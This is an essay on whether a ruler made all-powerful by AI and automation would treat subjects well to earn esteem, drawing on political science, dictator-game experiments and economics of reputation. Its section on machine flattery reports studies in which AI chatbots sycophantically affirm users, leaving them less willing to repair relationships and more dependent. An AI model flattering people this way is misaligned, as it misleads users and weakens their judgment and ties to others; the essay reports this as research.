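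5. He therefore has a reason to leave his subjects free to withhold their admiration.

The conclusion gives the ruler only one reason among many, and his dislike of criticism could outweigh it. It also doesn't directly cover food or medicine, so a ruler could let people insult him and still do nothing when they go hungry.

Even with free speech, people who live on what a ruler provides have a reason to flatter him, because they may worry that he will stop providing it. To be sure that their admiration was sincere, he would have to guarantee to keep providing for them whatever they thought of him, and make the guarantee hard for himself to revoke. They would then have an enforceable claim to that support and would no longer depend on his goodwill. A ruler who insisted on sincere admiration could therefore benefit his subjects a great deal.

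The research on status suggests that most rulers would want some admiration for its own sake, so the first premise is fairly safe, but the other three are much more doubtful.

### Rulers who accept insincere praise

Some rulers have collected praise that hardly anyone could have thought sincere. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen describes the cult of Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria from 1971 to 2000. Official propaganda presented him as all-knowing, and even as the country's premier pharmacist. Few Syrians believed such claims, and the people who produced them often didn't either, but in public Syrians acted "as if" they revered him.

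Wedeen tells of a young soldier she calls M. A visiting officer ordered M's unit to recount their dreams. One soldier said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it, and others offered similar visions. M recounted an obscene dream that insulted the officer, and the army beat and discharged him.

In Wedeen's view, the cult was useful because it was absurd. When people repeated things they did not believe, they demonstrated the regime's power over them and became its accomplices. They also found it hard to know who else had doubts. If she is right, the regime wanted obedience, and the cult is little evidence of whether Assad enjoyed the praise. But it shows that a government can accept insincere admiration for decades without feeling a need to make it sincere. A ruler whose machines kept order would have less use for this discipline and might stop demanding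 it. That would spare his subjects some humiliation but give them no influence over him.

Other rulers may believe the praise. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. Each person has a private opinion of the government and a public one, and will openly oppose it only when enough others do. In an example Kuran used to explain the revolutions of 1989, ten people have different thresholds for joining a protest. The first will protest alone, the second and third once 20 percent of the group is protesting, the fourth at 30 percent, and so on up to the ninth at 80 percent and the tenth at 100 percent. When the first person protests, only 10 percent of the group is protesting, so nobody follows. But if the second person becomes slightly angrier, so that 10 percent is enough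 for her, she joins, which brings in the third, and the protest grows until nine of the ten are protesting.

A ruler would have seen almost no difference between the two groups before the protest, since nine out of ten people in each appeared loyal. On December 21, 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a large rally in Bucharest that his officials had organized to show support for him. People in the crowd began to jeer, and television cameras showed his bewilderment. A firing squad executed him four days later.

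It is hard to know whether Ceaușescu had believed until then that the applause was sincere. If he knew it was false and enjoyed it anyway, his case contradicts the idea that only free admiration satisfies. If he thought it was real, as his bewilderment suggests, then a ruler can mistake forced admiration for the free kind. Either way, his desire to be admired gave him no reason to free anyone.

On Kuran's account, today's rulers have a practical reason to care whether admiration is sincere, because people who hide their hostility can suddenly overthrow them. A ruler whom no crowd could overthrow would not have that reason. He would find out what people really thought of him only if he were curious, or too proud to accept faked admiration.

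### Whether power makes people suspicious of praise

Experiments give Hiero some support. Inesi, Gruenfeld and Galinsky (2012) ran five studies of how powerful people interpret favors. In the first three, people with power were more likely to think someone had done them a favor for selfish reasons, which made them less thankful, less trusting and less eager to return it. In the fourth, which used income differences between spouses as a stand-in for power, higher-earning spouses were less committed to the marriage when they saw favors this way.

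*Poisoned Praise* (Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith, 2018) tested how people with power explain praise, rather than favors. The researchers told 121 students that they would work with a partner as a boss, a subordinate or an equal. The bosses believed that they controlled raffle money and research credits, much as a ruler controls what his dependents live on. Each student wrote an essay about resembling an animal and received a warm compliment on it from the fictitious partner. The students then rated possible reasons for the compliment. Bosses were more inclined than the others to attribute it to things such as the partner's wish to be liked, and less inclined to attribute it to their own creativity or personality.

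In a second experiment with 140 students, some received only lukewarm comments. Bosses discounted these too, so they may have been dismissing subordinates' opinions in general rather than suspecting flattery. But praised bosses also formed a worse impression of their partner than praised subordinates did, and this difference did not appear when the comments were lukewarm.

This result is awkward for the argument. A ruler who distrusts his subjects' praise could give them the freedom that would make it credible, but he could also despise them for flattering him, which takes no effort. The students in the experiment moved toward contempt, but they had no opportunity to free anyone, their power lasted less than an hour, and their partner was made up.

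Not all the evidence shows that power makes people cynical. *The paradox of power*, a 2019 paper by the psychologist Monica Bartlett and colleagues, reports that people with more power felt more gratitude, apparently because they had higher self-esteem. One of its studies manipulated power among 212 participants and found the same pattern. In Gonzaga University's article *When It Comes to Gratitude, Powerful People May Feel It More*, Bartlett suggests that people with high self-esteem more readily assume that others do things for them out of real regard. The article adds that the conflict with the earlier studies may come from the questions researchers asked.

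Subjects gain little whether a ruler doubts their praise or believes it. A suspicious ruler may look down on the people who praise him, while a confident one may believe them however frightened they are. The path to power probably favors confident people. The desire for esteem gives a ruler a reason to protect his subjects only if he is suspicious of their praise and still wants their good opinion in particular.

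### Chosen company and made-to-order minds

A ruler who insists on sincere admiration could still get it from somebody other than his subjects. In an online discussion of what a single all-powerful ruler would eventually become, one writer conjectured that nearly everyone has a deep wish to commune with others, to understand and be understood, and to do things together that nobody could do alone. He argued that only a true peer can satisfy this wish, someone who can surprise the ruler and has some control over their own future. A ruler who had conquered everything would then have a reason, however weak, not to subjugate everybody completely. Because the people he communed with would have ties to others, who would have ties to still others, his concern might spread to everyone over a very long time. The writer was unsure whether this would work on an immortal Genghis Khan, even after a thousand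 years.

A critic replied that the ruler would keep only companions he had chosen or created. A racist who spends his life among racist friends has no reason to develop sympathy for anyone else, and this ruler would never have to deal with outsiders again. The critic thought it very unlikely that only other humans could satisfy a person's social instincts, or even that humans would satisfy them best.

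The conjecture's author accused his critic of missing the point, which was about how people change over very long periods if they stay recognizably human. But he said such a ruler would need the company of human-like beings, and new beings could fit that description as well as existing people could. His argument gives some reason to hope that a ruler would eventually be kind to somebody, but much less reason to think that the people alive when the ruler took power would live to see that kindness or benefit from it.

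A ruler with made-to-order admirers faces a version of Hiero's problem. If they are built so that they must adore him, their adoration is no freer than a frightened subject's, and if they are built to be truly independent, they may dislike him. He could get around this by creating many independent minds, or meeting many independent people, and keeping only those who came to like him. Their admiration would be sincere and unforced, yet he would never hear a refusal. Courts have always worked partly this way, because people who dislike a ruler tend to stay away or lose their places.

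### Flattery from a machine

Ordinary people can already replace some human approval with approval from AI systems. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked with three AI systems about personal matters. The sycophantic system consistently affirmed the user's views, another stayed neutral, and the third challenged what users said. When asked which system they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

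In another of the studies, participants said that they valued encouragement and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. But other participants who talked with the sycophantic system rated it far higher on this kind of support than those who talked with the neutral one. A ruler might similarly say, as Hiero does, that only free admiration is worth having, and then find that he enjoys admiration from people who cannot refuse it.

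People who receive flattery often do not recognize it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a system that took their side or one that did not. Those who were told they were right became 25 percent more convinced of it and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the system more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Participants often called the flattering system fair, honest or objective. The comparison somewhat overstates the appeal of flattery, because the other system actively disapproved of what participants had done rather than staying neutral.

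An all-powerful ruler would know that his admirer was a machine. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of 801 participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person, although AI had written all the replies. Flattery swayed both groups equally, but participants who were told that the reply came from AI trusted its source less, thought the reply was worse and were less interested in returning for more. Humans therefore keep some advantage as admirers, at least for now.

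Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, went further and told some participants about the flattery itself. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that took their side, and some saw a banner throughout warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot's morality (by 0.18 standard deviations) and their wish to use it again (by 0.15). It did not detectably change how understood, validated and cared for they felt, or how right they thought they were, though the experiment could have missed very small changes.

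This weakens the optimist's claim that a ruler who had an AI make everyone admire him would largely defeat his own purpose. People enjoy praise even when they know it is unreliable. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A proud ruler could easily think this way about flattery. But these participants had not ordered the flattery they received. Someone who had might find it harder to enjoy, and no experiment has tested this on a person with real power.

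Some people do tire of constant agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions among ChatGPT users. About 1.3 percent of the discussions included complaints that the system agreed so constantly that its feedback was impossible to trust. Some users lost motivation when they realized their confidence rested on flattery, while others welcomed the support. People who complain online are not a representative sample, so the percentage is weak evidence of how common such disappointment is.

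Longer use of a sycophantic AI can also make human company less satisfying. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim, Hafner and their colleagues, most participants talked with an assigned AI system every other day. Those with the neutral system felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average, compared with 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic system. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real social life (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although it spent as much time with other people. Most participants had families, friends or colleagues they could not simply drop, but a ruler who needed nobody could drop his subjects whenever their company seemed like too much effort.

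Nearly half of the people who tried all three systems preferred one that did not flatter them, and those who chose the challenging system tended to value its objectivity. Some rulers would probably share that preference, but even those rulers could get candid criticism from a machine instead of from their subjects.

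## How a wish for esteem turns into better treatment

A ruler who wants people to think he is good can treat them well, pretend to, or find admirers who are easier to please. His choice depends on what he must give up for each option and how much esteem it brings. Economists have studied similar choices by ordinary people who vote, give blood or donate to charity.

### What observers conclude from a good deed

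In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Bénabou and Tirole explain good deeds by three motives: concern for the cause, desire for a material reward, and desire for a good reputation. Observers see the deed but not the motives, so they must guess how much of it came from kindness. In the model, the value of a person's reputation rises the more public-spirited observers judge him to be and falls the more greedy they judge him to be, and the deed's visibility multiplies both effects. Visibility covers the chance that anyone notices the deed, the number of people who hear about it, and how long the record lasts.

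Visibility seems to matter a good deal. Bénabou and Tirole note that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 percent of donations, although people admire them most. They also cite Patricia Funk's research on Switzerland's introduction of voting by mail, which made voting easier but meant that neighbors could no longer see who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell.

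A reward can make people less willing to do a good deed by making their motive doubtful. In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, Mellström and Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood donor program. Among women, 52 percent agreed when there was no payment, 30 percent when offered about $7, and 53 percent when they could give the money to a cancer charity. Men's rates varied much less. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more about being seen as compassionate, so they lose more when a payment casts doubt on why they gave.

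A king who feeds the poor while he fears a revolt gets little credit for kindness, because people can attribute the food to his fear. If machines protected him from revolt, the poor would lose most of their power over him, but treating them well would earn him more esteem, because nobody could attribute it to fear.

Observers could still suspect a generous ruler of vanity. Bénabou and Tirole show that when people differ in how much they care about their image, publicity partly offsets its own effect, because observers increasingly attribute good deeds to a desire for praise. In their model, once visibility is high, the extra giving it produces grows only with the cube root of visibility, so deeds would have to become eight times as visible to double the extra giving. More publicity would therefore give a ruler whom the whole world already watches little reason to become more generous.

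The model also applies when no one else is watching. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their actions. A ruler might feed people so that he can keep thinking of himself as generous. But Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which many seemingly generous people chose not to find out how their decisions would affect others, and then decided selfishly. A ruler could similarly protect his self-image by not asking for reports from poor districts.

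How much esteem a ruler gains or loses also depends on what other rulers do. If few of them look after people they do not need, one who does so wins honor, and nobody thinks much worse of the others. If nearly all of them do, generosity earns little honor, but neglect is a disgrace. Bénabou and Tirole show that when very selfish people are rare and everyone else is eager not to resemble them, the same group can settle into a habit of either contributing or not contributing. Two groups of rulers with similar characters could therefore end up behaving differently, one generous and the other neglectful.

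Failing to help people is less disgraceful for a ruler who has a good excuse. Past kings could blame hunger on a bad harvest or an empty treasury. A ruler with an enormous automated economy would find it much harder to persuade anyone that he could not afford to help.

### Esteem that nobody can buy

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit have asked whether people compete for esteem as they do for goods. In *The Economy of Esteem*, they argue that nobody can buy or sell esteem, but that people win more or less of it depending on what they do, how many others know about it and how they present themselves. An earlier article, *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000), explains why it is not for sale. People cannot decide to admire someone, because admiration is an involuntary response to how he seems to them. If they offered to admire him for a payment, he would know that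 he was buying only their praise and not their admiration.

Subjects therefore cannot bargain with their admiration the way workers bargain with their labor, but they also do not have to organize. A strike can fail because each worker leaves the sacrifice to the others. Esteem avoids this problem because, as Brennan and Pettit point out, people reward and punish one another just by noticing what others do and forming an opinion of it. A population with no unions, parties or newspapers could still despise a cruel ruler, though this would affect him only if he could tell what they thought and cared about it.

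People can choose whether to give a ruler some things that usually go with esteem, which Brennan and Pettit list as attention, testimony and association. Subjects might ignore his speeches or refuse to speak well of him to foreigners, and a respected visitor might refuse to appear beside him. If he can punish them for refusing, however, they may listen to him, praise him and appear beside him without admiring him.

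A ruler may also find it easier to win esteem for ability than for goodness. The social theorist Jon Elster wrote that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress", which Brennan and Pettit think is only partly true. A pianist who is obviously showing off still proves that she can play, but someone who is obviously trying to look kind gives weaker evidence of kindness, because he might behave differently when nobody is watching. A ruler who builds a city on Mars proves that he can do it whatever his motive, while people may discount his generosity to the poor. A vain ruler may therefore favor great projects over providing food and medicine.

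People give less credit for a good act done to win esteem, but they still give some. Brennan and Pettit imagine that Oskar Schindler saved his Jewish workers from the Nazi death camps because he could not bear their low opinion of him. People would still think far better of him than of a less vain man who did nothing, and the workers he saved would have even less reason to care about his motive.

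### Comparing the ruler's options

A simple model shows how these considerations might affect a ruler's choice. It is only an illustration, with invented values for things that nobody has measured in a real ruler. Apart from the chance *q* and the share *a*, every quantity is a percentage of the ruler's resources:

- *w* is the most he would give up to be thought good.
- *C* is the cost of really providing for people.
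- *s* is the cost of staging good treatment, or cosmetic satisfaction.
- *q* is the chance that somebody exposes the staging, in which case he gets no esteem.
- *a* is the share of *w* that substitute admirers can satisfy.
- *m* is the cost of those admirers.

If a ruler really provides for people, he gains *w* − *C*. If he stages it, he gets the esteem only when nobody exposes him, so his average gain is (1 − *q*)*w* − *s*. If he relies on substitute admirers, he gains *aw* − *m*. If he neglects people and does nothing else, he gains 0.

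Real provision beats neglect when *w* > *C*. It beats staging when *w* − *C* > (1 − *q*)*w* − *s*, which simplifies to *qw* > *C* − *s*. This means the esteem the ruler can expect to lose through exposure must be worth more than the resources he would save by staging. Real provision beats substitute admirers when (1 − *a*)*w* > *C* − *m*, which means the esteem he would miss by relying on substitutes must be worth more than the resources he would save.

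A stronger desire for esteem makes a ruler more likely to treat people well in all three comparisons, but only if *q* is above 0 and *a* is below 1. If nobody can expose him, or if an AI courtier fully satisfies that desire, he picks the cheapest option however vain he is.

If a ruler wants to deserve praise, in Adam Smith's sense, *q* is close to 1 and *a* is close to 0, unless he deceives himself. If he only likes to hear praise, *a* may be close to 1. The experiments with flattering AI systems suggest that people who only like to hear praise are common.

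Exposure might also disgrace the ruler as well as cancel the esteem. If the disgrace were as bad for him as the esteem was good, he would have twice as much to lose, and half the chance of exposure would be enough to deter staging. This is one way a strong norm among rulers could protect people even when observers seldom discovered the truth.

### When provision becomes cheap

Suppose the ruler controls the whole world economy and can give everyone a decent living for $20,000 a year. For 8.2 billion people, this would cost $164 trillion a year. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), world output in 2025 was $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, so no ruler could afford this today. In an economy 100 times as large, it would cost about 1.4 percent of output, and in one 1,000 times as large, about 0.14 percent.

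Let *w* be 10, so that he would give up as much as a tenth of his resources to be thought good. Let staging cost 0.2 percent and substitute admirers 0.02 percent. His gains are then as follows:

| What the ruler does | Economy 100 times today's | Economy 1,000 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| Really provides for people | 8.60 | 9.86 |
| Stages it with no chance of exposure | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| Stages it with a 20 percent chance of exposure | 7.80 | 7.80 |
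| Uses substitutes that satisfy 99 percent of his desire | 9.88 | 9.88 |
| Uses substitutes that satisfy 95 percent of his desire | 9.48 | 9.48 |
| Neglects people | 0 | 0 |

In the smaller economy, really providing for people serves a ruler better than staging it only if the chance of exposure is above 12 percent. Some governments have hidden even famines from foreign visitors, so a ruler might accept that risk. Both kinds of substitutes also serve him better than real provision, which would be the better choice only if they satisfied less than about 86 percent of his desire for esteem.

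In the larger economy, real provision costs less than staging it, so the ruler would choose to provide even if nobody could ever expose a pretense. He would no longer choose a substitute that satisfies 95 percent of his desire, though he would still narrowly prefer one that satisfies 99 percent, by 9.88 to 9.86.

The result about staging depends on its cost growing with the economy, which might happen if audiences became harder to fool as they acquired better AI of their own. If staging cost a fixed sum instead, it would take only 0.02 percent of the larger economy and would again be cheaper than real provision. Even then, a chance of exposure above 1.2 percent would deter the ruler from staging, because greater wealth makes the cost of real provision small relative to the value of what the ruler wants.

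A more serious problem is that standards of generosity may rise. Brennan and Pettit argue that people judge others largely by comparison, so someone who keeps the pavement outside his house clean wins more admiration if his neighbors don't. An allowance of $20,000 might look generous in one economy and insulting in one ten times as rich. If observers expected the ruler to give the same share of his wealth as before, he would have to provide $200,000 a head, and real provision would again cost 1.4 percent. He might then give people enough to live on and only pretend to provide the rest, which would be far better for them than neglect.

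### Whether slight goodwill would be enough

Many people who are optimistic about life under a small elite rely more on how little it would cost the elite to provide for everyone else than on the elite's vanity. Alexander (2026) makes this argument half in jest in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate. If people like him end up owning galaxies, Alexander writes, the worst that could happen to his readers is each owning a terraformed moon.

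The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* applies similar reasoning to people living under superintelligent AI. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers get something valuable from them, whereas such an AI would have no use for people and so no reason to exploit them. If the AI was also far too strong for people to threaten, it could keep them well with only a small share of its resources. The argument holds only if whoever is in charge cares about people at least a little.

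In the model, a ruler might need very little goodwill to provide for everyone. In the larger economy, a ruler who was indifferent to esteem would do so if people's welfare was worth more than 0.14 percent of his resources to him. For a ruler who was tempted by nearly perfect AI admirers, 0.03 percent would be enough. A desire for esteem that was almost strong enough by itself could therefore still protect people if the ruler also had a little goodwill.

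Goodwill toward strangers is less certain to last. A commenter on another essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, objected that Alexander relies too heavily on the wealthy remaining altruistic toward people far away. He thought such altruism depends on culture, which superintelligence would change in ways nobody can predict. Amodei's pledge is also one man's promise, made while he still needed employees, customers and a government's permission to operate.

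The optimist's opponent in the 2026 debate about all-powerful rulers had a different objection, that abundance would never arrive if several rulers competed. Each could always put more resources into the contest, and those who didn't would be conquered by those who did. He argued that the winners would tend to be those who cared least about ordinary people. He also thought that if people were naturally generous enough for the optimist's argument to work, rich societies would not have so much easily preventable homelessness.

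The optimist replied that the most intense competition would probably be brief, since rulers cannot keep building weapons forever without using them. He added that even 1 percent of a vastly larger economy would make people richer than they have ever been, but his opponent was not persuaded that they would get it.

Generosity would handicap a ruler more if he gave a fixed share of his growing resources than if he gave a fixed sum. Suppose two rulers start with equal resources, which double every year when reinvested, and one of them spends 1.4 percent of his resources on his people at the start of each year. After fifty years he has about half as much as his rival. But if he spends only the first year's sum every year, its share of his resources roughly halves each time, and he never falls more than 2.8 percent behind. A fixed allowance would therefore be a small handicap while growth was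 fast. It could matter more if growth stopped, or if even a slight lead was enough to win a war.

Rulers could remove the handicap by agreeing that all of them must pay. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, call this a philanthropic equilibrium. The owners of the robots value one another's cooperation, and each cooperates only with those who make a yearly transfer to the rest of the population. Trammell and Ho think this arrangement is fragile, because a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it. They know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

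Nearly every developed country already supports many people whose labor has little market value, especially the old and the disabled. This counts against the idea that transfers must stop when people are no longer useful. But many of these people can vote, and most have relatives who work and pay taxes, advantages that a wholly dependent population would lack.

Competition might even help people if rulers competed for subjects. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Alexander, 2025) speculates about several futures, including one in which rich people make themselves god-kings of different planets and attract subjects by offering better living conditions. People would regain some leverage, as long as they could leave. In another scenario, the rich fill the galaxy with their own descendants or with people they have designed, and everyone else stays on Earth. These rulers would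 not need to compete for subjects, because they could create their own.

### What wealth does not make cheaper

In the model, expense is the only reason to withhold good treatment, but a ruler may have others. If he enjoys seeing people suffer, he gives up that pleasure as well as money when he provides for them, and a richer economy does not reduce the lost pleasure. In the larger economy, real provision beat the weaker substitutes by 9.86 to 9.48. A taste for cruelty worth only 0.4 percent of his resources would reverse this, so slight ill will can matter as much as slight goodwill when provision is very cheap.

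Some rulers might also have projects that could use any amount of resources. One commenter on the essay about capital argued that a person could do almost as much with half a planet as with a whole one. Another replied that more resources might let that person live twice as long. A ruler who agreed with the first commenter would hardly miss the resources needed to feed everyone. But a ruler who wanted to live as long as physically possible, or to build more than any rival, could always find another use for the last 0.14 percent.

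Rights are different again, because they reduce the ruler's control. Letting people criticize him, leave, or take him to court requires almost no material resources, so he could do it today. Becoming 1,000 times richer would not make him any more willing to lose an argument or a lawsuit. Observers can also see full shops and new hospitals more easily than whether patients dare to complain. A ruler who wanted to be thought good could give everyone a comfortable life, earn sincere admiration for it, and leave them with no way to object if he changed his mind.

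## Experiments in which one person holds all the power

Economists study absolute power on a small scale with an experiment called the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player, the dictator, some money, often $10, and asks how much he wants to share with a second player, who must accept whatever he decides. The players usually don't know each other's identities and play only once, so the second player can't reward the dictator for sharing or punish him for keeping the money. The subjects of a ruler whose machines do all the work would have the same lack of leverage.

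### How much dictators give

Engel (2011) is a meta-analysis of more than a hundred of these experiments. Dictators gave away 28 percent of the money on average, but about 36 percent of them gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave everything. They tended to give more when the recipient seemed needy or otherwise deserving.

Nearly two-thirds of people with complete power over a stranger's payment gave something up. They may have cared about the stranger, or they may have wanted to avoid looking selfish. Researchers have tried to separate these motives in several experiments.

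### Giving when nobody can see

In the 1990s, the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues suspected that dictators gave partly because the experimenter could see their choices, so they designed a double-blind version in which even the experimenter could not find out who had given what. Dictators took an envelope of dollar bills and blank slips of paper to a private spot, removed any combination of bills and slips, sealed the envelope, and handed it back. About two-thirds gave nothing. Hoffman's group later varied the degree of anonymity, and Buchanan (2017) notes in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* that dictators offered less money when they had more anonymity.

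Being seen can discourage dictators from keeping everything. *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) cites an experiment by Bohnet and Frey in which a third of anonymous dictators kept everything, but none did when dictator and recipient could see each other. The players were all taking the same course, so some may have expected to meet again.

Pictures of eyes do not seem to be enough to make dictators more generous. Haley and Fessler (2005) reported that more dictators gave something when a pair of stylized eyes appeared on their computer screen. But Northover and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, pooled more than 20 experiments in each of two meta-analyses and found no reliable effect. There is much better evidence that dictators respond to real people who will learn what they did.

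### Hiding behind chance

Andreoni and Bernheim also tested what dictators do when they have an excuse. They recruited 120 students from economics courses, and each dictator divided $20 with a partner. Sometimes a random division replaced the dictator's choice. Everyone in the room could see how much each recipient got, but not whether the dictator had chosen it.

In one version, the recipient got either $1 or $19 whenever chance decided the split. When chance never decided, 69 percent of dictators gave half and 3 percent gave exactly $1. When chance decided three-quarters of the time, only 34 percent of the dictators who were free to choose gave half, and 48 percent gave exactly $1. In the other version, chance gave the recipient either nothing or the full $20. The more often chance decided, the more dictators gave nothing, and nobody gave $1. Many dictators evidently chose whichever stingy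 amount people could blame on chance. But appearances were not everyone's only concern, since about a third of the dictators free to choose in the first version gave half even when they could easily have passed off a $1 gift as chance.

A ruler could avoid blame in a similar way. People in a hungry district may not know whether to blame the ruler, a local official or a fault in the delivery system, and the ruler has a reason to leave them unsure.

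### Leaving before the recipient finds out

Some people will pay to avoid a situation in which others expect them to be generous. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University to divide $10. Before the recipients heard about the game, the researchers offered each dictator $9 to leave. If a dictator left, the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been money to share.

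Leaving with $9 makes no sense for someone who cares only about money, since he could stay and keep $10. It also makes no sense for someone who cares about the recipient, since he could keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators left, as did 9 of 21 in a second study. Across both studies, 43 dictators had decided to give something before they heard about the $9, and 17 of them left.

The second study also included a private game, in which recipients got any gift as an unexplained bonus and never learned that somebody had chosen the amount. Only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave this game, so those who paid to leave the ordinary game were probably trying to avoid the recipient's judgment. More than half of the dictators in the private game still gave something. Their average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game, but with so few people this difference could be due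 to chance.

Dana and colleagues describe the motive with a formula:

*U* = *X* − *m* − α|μ − *m*|

*U* is the dictator's satisfaction, *X* is the money he controls, *m* is what he gives, μ is what he thinks the recipient expects, and α is how much it bothers him to give an amount different from μ. Suppose he controls $10 and thinks the recipient expects $5, and each dollar he falls short feels as bad as losing 40 cents, so α is 0.4. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 8 to him, and giving half is worth 5. Leaving is worth 9, because a recipient who has not heard of the game expects nothing. He therefore leaves, as would anyone with an α above 0.2, including people with an α above 1, who would have given half if they had stayed.

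A ruler who felt this way might spend money on lowering people's expectations. He could hide how rich the economy had become, or teach his subjects that a small allowance was all anyone could reasonably want. As long as they did not feel let down, he might be satisfied, even if he knew they were worse off than they needed to be.

Dana and colleagues compare leaving the game to the ring of Gyges, a story in Plato's *Republic* about a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, then murders the king and takes his throne. They argue that invisibility frees people to be unjust more than invincibility does, because someone nobody can punish may still feel inhibited if he knows that everyone despises him. Machines that can fight and police would make a ruler nearly invincible, but his subjects could still despise him if they knew what he was doing. If he also controlled what they knew,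 he would be effectively invisible too.

### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid learning what their choices do to others. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), which Bénabou and Tirole cite, reports an experiment on this. In the basic version, each dictator chose either $6 for himself and $1 for the recipient, or $5 for each. About 74 percent chose the equal split.

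In the other version, the dictator still got $6 from the first option and $5 from the second, but he did not know what the recipient would get. A coin flip had decided whether the recipient's payments were the same as before or swapped, in which case the first option was better for both players. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half chose not to. When the two players' interests conflicted, only 37 percent of dictators chose the equal split, and everyone who had not looked took the $6.

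Clicking a button takes a little effort, and people may feel less guilty about failing to act than about acting. Larson and Capra (2009) removed both explanations in a follow-up by making dictators open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payments. They also made the experiment double-blind. The share choosing the equal split fell from 78 percent when dictators were shown the recipient's payments to 22 percent when they could avoid seeing them. The experiment had only 27 dictators, so these percentages are rough.

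A much larger body of evidence confirms the effect but suggests it is usually smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. People acted altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid this information than when they received it automatically. This fits the idea that people use ignorance as an excuse so they can keep thinking well of themselves. In experiments by the economist Zachary Grossman, some people paid to remain ignorant, and many who avoided the information before deciding were willing to see it afterward.

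These results suggest that a ruler may prefer not to ask about his subjects. This weakens the 2026 debate optimist's hope that a superintelligent adviser would end the suffering dictators cause through ignorance. A simple safeguard would be an adviser that reported on everyone's welfare without being asked and that the ruler could not silence, since people are kinder when they cannot avoid the facts.

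### When dictators can take as well as give

In most dictator games, the worst a dictator can do is keep everything, but a ruler can usually also take what people already have. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave some students at the University of Maryland this power. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5. One group of dictators could only give, while others could also take some of the recipient's money. In the last group, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

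| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players earned their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The option to take a single dollar halved the share of dictators who gave anything. When dictators could take everything, at least half of them took $4.50 or more. Bardsley (2008) had already found a similar effect when dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Engel's meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect of an option to take. But according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalog of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalyzed his data and found that the option does matter, while the rest of his results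 held up.

List thinks that letting dictators take as well as give changes what they and recipients expect. A dictator who gives nothing looks selfish if he could only give, but restrained if he could also have taken. A ruler who could seize everything his subjects owned might similarly think well of himself for leaving them alone, and they might be grateful. But being left alone would not help people who had no other means of support.

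Dictators were much more restrained when both players had worked for their money. Two-thirds neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything. This suggests that many people respect what others have earned even when they could take it without penalty. But this respect may not protect people whose work nobody needs, because they would have earned little or nothing. Savings from before AI replaced their labor might be safer from a ruler than a new allowance.

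### More power over more people

Rulers control large numbers of people and have many ways to profit from them. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested the effects of both kinds of power on students at a Swiss business school. In the first of two studies, 162 leaders each decided once how to pay themselves and either one or three followers. All of them could leave the payments roughly unchanged, give up a little to help the followers, or gain 50 points while the followers lost a total of 60. Some could also gain 150 points while the followers lost 180.

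An estimated 39 percent of leaders with one follower and three options chose selfishly. The estimate was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with a fourth option, and 78 percent with both.

These numbers do not isolate the effect of power on character. Three followers shared the same total loss, so the milder selfish option took 20 points from each of them instead of 60, and leaders may have minded that less. The fourth option was also more tempting. But real rulers face both conditions. A policy that takes a little from each of a million people can make a ruler very rich without seeming to harm any of them seriously.

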